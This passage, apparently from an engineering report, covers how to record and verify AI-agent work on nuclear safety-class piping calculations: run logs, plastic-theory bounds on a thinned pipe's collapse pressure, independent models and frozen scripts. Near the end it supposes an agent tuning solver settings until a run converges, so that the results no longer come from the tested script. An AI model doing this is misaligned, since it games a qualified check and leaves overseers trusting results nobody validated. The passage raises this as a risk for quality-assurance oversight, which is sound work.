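NQA-1 requires the company to work out how any software error affects past uses of the program. Suppose an engineer discovers five years later that the agent ignores general notes. With good records, the company can search for every line where the agent set the allowance to zero, instead of checking all 400 lines again.

For each agent run that contributes to a design, the company should keep:

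- the model's name and exact version, and the version of the harness
- the full prompt, including the standing instructions
- every input value, with the document and revision it came from
- the sampling settings
- a log of every program the agent called and what came back, including failed attempts
- the output as the agent delivered it, and any changes an engineer made
- the checker's version and result, and the name of the person who approved the design.

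Failed attempts belong in the log because the agent may have changed an assumption between runs. If the first run included the right allowance and the second left it out, that would be an obvious warning.

If the agent only wrote the script, the company can keep one copy of the prompt and log with the development file. The record for each line then needs only the inputs, output, script version and approval. The test records for the script must identify the program and computer, the date, the tester, the test problems, the results and who evaluated them, and what the company did about any deviations.

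A log can't explain why a model dropped the allowance, but it does show which pipes to check.

### When there is no formula

Suppose twenty years later, inspectors find a patch in a straight pipe where the wall is down to 6.02 millimetres, compared with 8.11 elsewhere. EPRI's 2009 procedure starts by treating the whole circumference as 6.02 millimetres thick. The pipe fails this check because a pipe that thin is acceptable only up to 7.75 megapascals. The last resort is a finite-element analysis of the thinned area. A nonlinear model, which follows the steel as it yields and passes load to the thicker metal around it, might show that the pipe is still strong enough.

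No formula gives the exact answer for an irregular patch, but an engineer can work out limits. In standard plastic theory, adding metal to a pipe can't lower its collapse pressure. The thinned pipe's collapse pressure must therefore lie between that of a pipe 6.02 millimetres thick throughout and one 8.11 millimetres thick throughout. For a long pipe with closed ends and no other loads, the collapse pressure is

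p = (2/√3) σ ln(R/r)

where σ is the steel's yield strength and R and r are the outer and inner radii. With a yield strength of 276 megapascals, the limits are 18.0 and 24.5 megapascals. If the agent's model gives 31, something is wrong. If it gives 22 and the true value is 19, this check won't reveal the error.

Comparing the inputs with the inspection record would still catch a wrong thickness or yield strength, but it won't show whether the mesh is fine enough or whether the model applies the pressure in small enough steps.

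This makes verifying the agent beforehand even less practical. If a specialist needs three days for each reference answer, 299 answers would take about four years, and they would only support a claim that the error rate is below 1% for similar patches.

Verifying every result becomes the main plan. A second analyst would build a separate model from the inspection record, preferably with a different solver, and investigate any difference larger than a tolerance they set beforehand. This could take days, but a plant shouldn't have many such patches. A burst test on a pipe with a patch machined to the same depth would be stronger evidence. The company would probably need the regulator's agreement too, whoever did the analysis. In 2009 EPRI reported that the NRC had accepted no method for thinned safety-class piping short of meeting the original design equations.

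A frozen script is still useful if similar patches keep appearing. It could build the mesh from the thickness measurements, apply the pressure in fixed steps and run a qualified solver. The company would check its results against burst tests and independent models, and use it only for the range of patches those checks covered. When the solver fails to converge, the script should stop and leave the case to an analyst. If an agent adjusted the settings until the solver converged, the company would no longer be using the script it had tested.
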